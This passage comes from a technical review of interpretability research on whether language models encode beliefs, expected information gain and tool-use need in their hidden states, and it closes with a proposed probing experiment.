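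b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j, x) / P(x)

Here T(i, j, x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the overall probability of x.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Each of its three states determines which of these comes next. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the formula for expected gain to the observer's uncertainty about the state.

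| Digits so far | Chance that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit is next | Entropy of the next digit | Expected gain from seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 bit | 0.67 bits |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 bit | 0 |

The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every row, so nothing computed from the output probabilities could distinguish the three cases. The belief state differs between them, so it matters whether hidden states contain it.

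To find out, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on another three-state process and fitted a linear regression from its final hidden states, each 64 numbers long, to the ideal observer's beliefs. The possible beliefs form a fractal pattern, and the regression reproduced it. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the regression no longer reproduced the pattern.

They also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The beliefs could be recovered by regression only from all the layers together. They were missing from the final layer, probably because distinctions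 that don't affect the next token are no longer useful there. A probe for expected gain that uses only the final layer could fail for the same reason.

Calculating expected information gain takes both the belief and the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The designers of these experiments know those probabilities. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies transformers trained on games of chance, points out that the probabilities of the next observation are a linear function of the belief, plus a constant. In the earlier example about the capital of Georgia, the expected gain from asking where the user lives was 0.53 bits when both readings were equally likely, and it falls to zero as either one becomes certain. No linear function of the belief has that shape, so a program would have to read the belief first and then apply the formula. If a linear probe could read the gain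 directly, that would be better evidence that the network had computed it.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks store beliefs about independent facts in separate, perpendicular subspaces. Ten independent yes-or-no facts would then take ten numbers, where a full joint distribution can require 1,023. The separation would also make it easier to read the uncertainty about one fact by itself. However, this representation preserves all the information only while the facts remain independent, and an answer such as "exactly one of those two is true" makes them dependent.

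### Closer to ordinary language

Nobody can write down the latent states behind ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. Jerpelea steered Gemma 2 2B along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with a probability of 95 per cent and otherwise shifted to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents and compared its hidden states with the beliefs of an ideal observer that knew both the ring and the steered model's probabilities.

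| | R² for the ideal belief | Active direction identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on text from the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Model trained on text with jumps to any direction | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | – | 76.2% |

Guessing among the eight directions would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The second model had seen the same directions but had no ring to learn, so most of the first model's score must come from recognising the traces each direction leaves in the text. Only the difference of 0.08 seems to reflect knowledge of how the hidden variable moves. The two models also scored the same on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the ring doesn't help, which is consistent with this explanation. A belief recovered this imprecisely would give at best a rough estimate of expected information gain.

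Pretrained language models can track the hidden state of a process from the prompt alone. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, and the language models' predictions usually approached those of an ideal observer. In Qwen3 1.7B, a linear probe with enough inputs recovered the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

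To test whether the model used this information, Dai and colleagues replaced the hidden state for one sequence with the state for another and checked whether the prediction changed to match. It did in later layers. When the task required tracking over long stretches, replacing the state in the first three layers did not have this effect, even though the probe already worked there. This may only mean that later layers gathered the information again from previous tokens, which the replacement did not change. OLMo 2 1B is a clearer case of a model not using information it contains. Its hidden states also contained the ideal belief, but replacing them never changed its predictions in the way the belief implied.

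Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the belief from a short window of recent tokens. Of the methods they compared, a weighted sum over the last four tokens best explained what drove the predictions. If models do the same with conversations, which is a large extrapolation, any estimate of information gain would be wrong whenever an important clue came before the window.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve. When the curve's average then jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted average followed quickly, but the predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens. The first numbers after the jump therefore raised the model's entropy even though they were highly informative.

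The hidden states for different averages lay along a curved path. Probes trained on one stretch did worse the further away the researchers tested them, so a single linear probe may not work over a wide range of beliefs. Sarfati and colleagues call these states posteriors, but they mostly measured the model's prediction for the next number. A model that was certain of the distribution would still predict a wide range of numbers, but would learn nothing from seeing more. Expected information gain depends on uncertainty about the distribution, which this measurement doesn't isolate.

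### When the decoder does the inference

An accurate probe doesn't establish whether the network computed a belief or only stored the evidence for one. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) use the term "readout fallacy" for confusing the two. A network that only copied its inputs would pass an ordinary probing test, because a powerful enough decoder could do the inference itself.

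The stricter test requires that one decoder can recover the posterior from the network's activations and that another cannot recover the original inputs from them, since a real belief state discards information that no longer matters. A weaker version lets the network keep other information if the posterior is encoded in a linear subspace that holds nothing else.

The researchers applied the test to small networks that had learned to combine two noisy cues, add two uncertain quantities, or track a moving one. The networks performed these tasks well but failed the strict test. In the first two tasks, the inputs were about as easy to recover from these networks as from a network that copied them. The tracking networks discarded some of the past, but much less than an ideal method would, even with only five units. None of the tasks gave consistent evidence for the weaker version beyond what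 the task itself made easy.

Kalburge and Lengyel did not test transformers, and the strict version may be unreasonable for a language model, whose hidden states have to carry much more than one belief. But the near-perfect probe at layer 1 of Qwen3 may well be an example of the fallacy, because the hidden state at that depth may be little more than a record of recent tokens. Whether the network or the probe does the inference matters for any claim that the model has an estimate of gain it could use, but not for a program that only has to decide whether to search.

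### Predicting the need for a tool

The strongest probe results come from predicting whether a model needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 kinds of task with easy and hard versions. Arithmetic ranges from small sums to numbers in the trillions, and factual questions range from the capital of France to invented events. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. A logistic regression predicted this label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

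The AUROC was at least 0.83 within every difficulty level, so the probe did more than separate easy versions from hard ones. But the training and test sets contained the same kinds of task, so the probe could have learned which kinds of task and which sizes of number the model tends to fail on.

On their own, the models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Sun and colleagues got better results by using the probe to choose the first sentence of the reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 per cent, while the best prompting method with similar accuracy cut calls by 4.2 per cent. The probe is useful, but the title goes too far in saying that the models "already know", because the regression was trained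 to recognise failure on 900 labelled tasks, training that the models did not have.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) defined need more strictly. They ran each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The table gives their results for 4,000 arithmetic problems, with call rates calculated from their counts.

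| Model | Called the calculator when it was necessary | Called it when it was unnecessary | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Three of the models called the calculator about twice as often when it was needed as when it wasn't, while the smallest Llama called it slightly less often when it was needed. On TruthfulQA, between 30.8 and 41.8 per cent of decisions about whether to use a search tool were wrong.

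Cheng and colleagues used probes on hidden states and could often predict both whether a call was needed and whether the model would make one. In late layers at the last token, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. In most cases where the model decided wrongly, the first probe had judged the need correctly, which they describe as a gap between knowing and doing.

Some of the gap comes from the definition. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, and answering directly isn't obviously a mistake for such a model. The perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. If need and calling are only loosely related in the data, probes trained on them will usually point in different directions, whatever the cause. Still, a model that calls a calculator less often when it needs one makes poor use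 of whatever information it has.

### What the request alone reveals

A classifier that reads only the user's request might also predict need, since trillion-scale multiplication is easy to recognise. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with the request text alone for predicting something different, which tool a request requires. They averaged the hidden states from a few example requests for each tool and matched new requests to the closest average. A sentence encoder, a separate network that turns the request into a vector, did about as well without access to the model. On a benchmark with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75 per cent of the time and the hidden states 43 to 77 per cent, depending on the model.

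The hidden states could still contain information about the model's own choice. Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. In Gemma 3 4B, the final-layer readout matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. The two tied in Qwen3 4B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the difference was too small to pass a preset threshold. So such a probe may mostly detect the meaning of the request, and the tool-necessity results need the same control.

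Long-running agents may also need information that has dropped out of their context. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden state just before each action to predict whether the agent needed earlier evidence again. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.549 for a baseline that included context length and number of turns. However, another language model produced the labels by reading the agents' histories, so the probe was predicting that model's judgement. They did not test whether restoring the evidence at those points changed what the agent believed.

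### How much a passage helps

Once a search has returned a passage, the relevant quantity is the change it causes. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, define it for a question Q, a passage C and the correct answer y:

gain = ln p(y | Q, C) − ln p(y | Q)

If a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 1.39 nats, and if a misleading passage lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, the gain is −1.39 nats.

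This calculation requires the correct answer, so Liu and colleagues constructed a stand-in from the network's internals:

Ψ = ECS − λ × PKS

ECS, the external context score, measures how similar the answer's final hidden states are to the parts of the passage that received the most attention. PKS, the parametric knowledge score, measures how much the feedforward networks change the word predictions, on the theory that these networks supply facts from training. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale. A high Ψ should mean the answer draws more on the passage than on the model's memory.

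They tested Ψ on TriviaQA with original passages, passages in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and unrelated passages. They report that Ψ separated the helpful passages from the others better than asking the model how confident it was. This is a little surprising, because a model can rely on a passage without benefiting from it. Llama 3 8B answered 70.8 per cent of the questions correctly with no passage, 88.8 per cent with a correct passage and 35.8 per cent with an altered one, so it evidently relied on false passages too. Ψ might do worse on errors that are harder to spot than these substitutions. It also can't help a program decide whether to search, because computing it requires the passage.

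### Before the answer arrives

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, came closer to estimating expected gain by probing a model after it had asked a question but before it received an answer. Partway through a mathematics problem, a student model asks a teacher model a question. The probe takes the student's hidden states from before and after the question and predicts how often the student will solve the problem once the teacher has replied. Using both states worked better than using either alone, with Brier scores of 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B.

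These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right. If a model solves 88 per cent of problems, predicting 0.88 every time gives a Brier score of about 0.11. Larger models are right more often, which could explain much of why their scores are better.

The probe also predicts the chance of success after the answer, not how much the answer raises that chance. If a student has a 90 per cent chance of success both before and after a question, the question gets a high score even though it didn't improve the student's chances. Subtracting the chance of success without the question would give something like the value of information, measured in accuracy.

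Luo and colleagues used the probe to decide when to intervene. Their program sampled several questions. If the lowest predicted success rate was 0.6 or less, it intervened and asked the teacher the highest-scoring question. The interventions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. For Qwen3-14B without extended reasoning, accuracy went from 88.5 to 89.1 per cent on MATH500 and from 96.0 to 95.4 per cent on GSM8K, with both changes within the margin of error. Olmo-3 did improve on MATH500, from 91.2 to 97.0 per cent.

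The results were weak because the student had little to learn from the teacher, which in most of the experiments was another copy of the student with the same information. A probe can detect that a solution is going wrong even when no question the student could ask would fix it.

### Information peaks in reasoning

Some researchers have looked for information gain within a model's written reasoning, where the model receives no outside answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated the mutual information between a reasoning model's hidden state at each token and its hidden state for the reference answer. The estimate stayed low for most tokens and jumped at 0.5 to 5 per cent of them. The words most often predicted from the hidden states at these peaks were "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Models without reasoning training had weaker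 peaks.

The estimate comes from a statistic called HSIC, which measures whether examples that are close together in one set of vectors also tend to be close together in another. HSIC can detect dependence but doesn't measure it in bits. The estimate also requires the reference answer, so a program could not compute it while solving a new problem.

Qian and colleagues link the peaks to accuracy with two theorems about the error rate p_e. The upper bound is:

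p_e ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σ I(y; hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)]

The sum is the total information that the hidden states hold about the answer y, counting at each step only what earlier steps did not contain. For example, with four equally likely answers and 1.5 bits of information, the best possible guess from the hidden states would be wrong at most 25 per cent of the time. But a model could have the answer fully encoded and still write down a different one, the kind of gap that Cheng and colleagues describe. The peaks also don't measure the terms in the sum, because Qian and colleagues estimated each hidden state's information separately. A peak at "Wait" could therefore reflect information that earlier states already contained.

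The experiments do show that the words matter. Preventing the models from writing them substantially reduced accuracy, whereas blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect. This agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues on expressions of doubt, but it can be explained without peaks, since a model that can't write "wait" is less likely to go back and check its work.

### Predicting the next hidden state

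Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measured change without a reference answer. They inserted an extra layer that compresses each hidden state hₜ into a short code zₜ, and trained another component to predict that code from the earlier ones. The loss at each step is the KL divergence between the two:

L(t) = KL( q(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) )

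This is the amount of information in the new hidden state that the earlier codes did not predict.

It has the same form as a standard measure of the information gained from one answer, the divergence of the new belief from the old one. That measure differs from the drop in entropy. When the program in the Georgia example assigned 90 per cent probability to the state and received a "no", its entropy rose by 0.53 bits, but its new belief diverged from the old one by 0.74 bits. Averaged over both replies, the two measures agree, at 0.21 bits.

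Herrmann and colleagues trained a transformer on four kinds of sequence. Random tokens produced the highest next-token loss but a low hidden-state loss, because there was nothing in them to learn. Hidden-state loss was also low for memorised sequences and sequences from familiar rules. It was high only for sequences from unfamiliar rules, which the model had to work out as it read. Token entropy doesn't separate randomness from information the model can learn, so it can be as high for a coin toss as for a useful question.

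More complicated rules gave higher hidden-state losses, with a correlation of 0.37 after the researchers controlled for next-token loss. That leaves about 86 per cent of the remaining variation unexplained. In Llama 3.2 3B, solutions to mathematics problems were more likely to be correct when their hidden-state loss was high.

The loss covers everything that changes in the hidden state, including topic and style, so it can't isolate what a model learned about one particular question. It also depends on the predictor, since a poor one would make routine changes look new. The loss can be computed only after the model has read the token. Estimating the expected gain from it would mean averaging over all the texts that might come next, which requires the simulations that a probe was supposed to replace.

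### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict exact values of expected information gain. The training labels would be easy to produce. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) calculates expected gain in a guessing game from how a yes-or-no question divides the remaining candidates, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the same quantity to score questions in Twenty Questions.

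Those games would need one change. If every answer is truthful, the expected gain is equal to the entropy of the answer, so a probe could succeed just by reading how unsure the model is about whether "yes" or "no" comes next. Some of the answers have to be unreliable. An experiment could go like this:

1. Give the model a list of animals with their traits, along with the questions and answers so far, so that the remaining candidates follow from the text.
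2. State how often the answerer is wrong about each type of trait, from never to half the time.
3. Add a new question and save the hidden states at its last token, before any answer.
4. Label the question with its exact gain, using the formula from the Battleship study with the remaining candidates in place of the sampled boards.
5. Fit the probe on some animals, traits and phrasings, and test it on others.

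A yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities into two equally likely halves has an expected information gain of 1 bit if the answerer is always truthful, and zero if the answerer is wrong half the time. The entropy of the answer is 1 bit in both cases, so a probe that gave both questions the same score would be measuring entropy rather than information gain.

The same question should also appear after different histories. "Does it live in water?" gives 1 bit of information when half the remaining animals do, and none once the player knows that the animal is a fish. A probe could not tell these cases apart just by recognising well-worded questions. The baselines should include the entropy of the model's "yes" and "no" probabilities, Choudhury and colleagues' output-based estimate, the number of candidates left, and a second model that reads the same text. Comparing a linear probe for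 gain with a method that probes the belief and then applies the formula would help show whether the network does the calculation itself.

In the last step, researchers would steer the model's hidden states along the probe's direction while it chooses between two questions. If the model uses an estimate of information gain, this steering should change which question it picks, and steering along a direction for answer entropy should have less effect.
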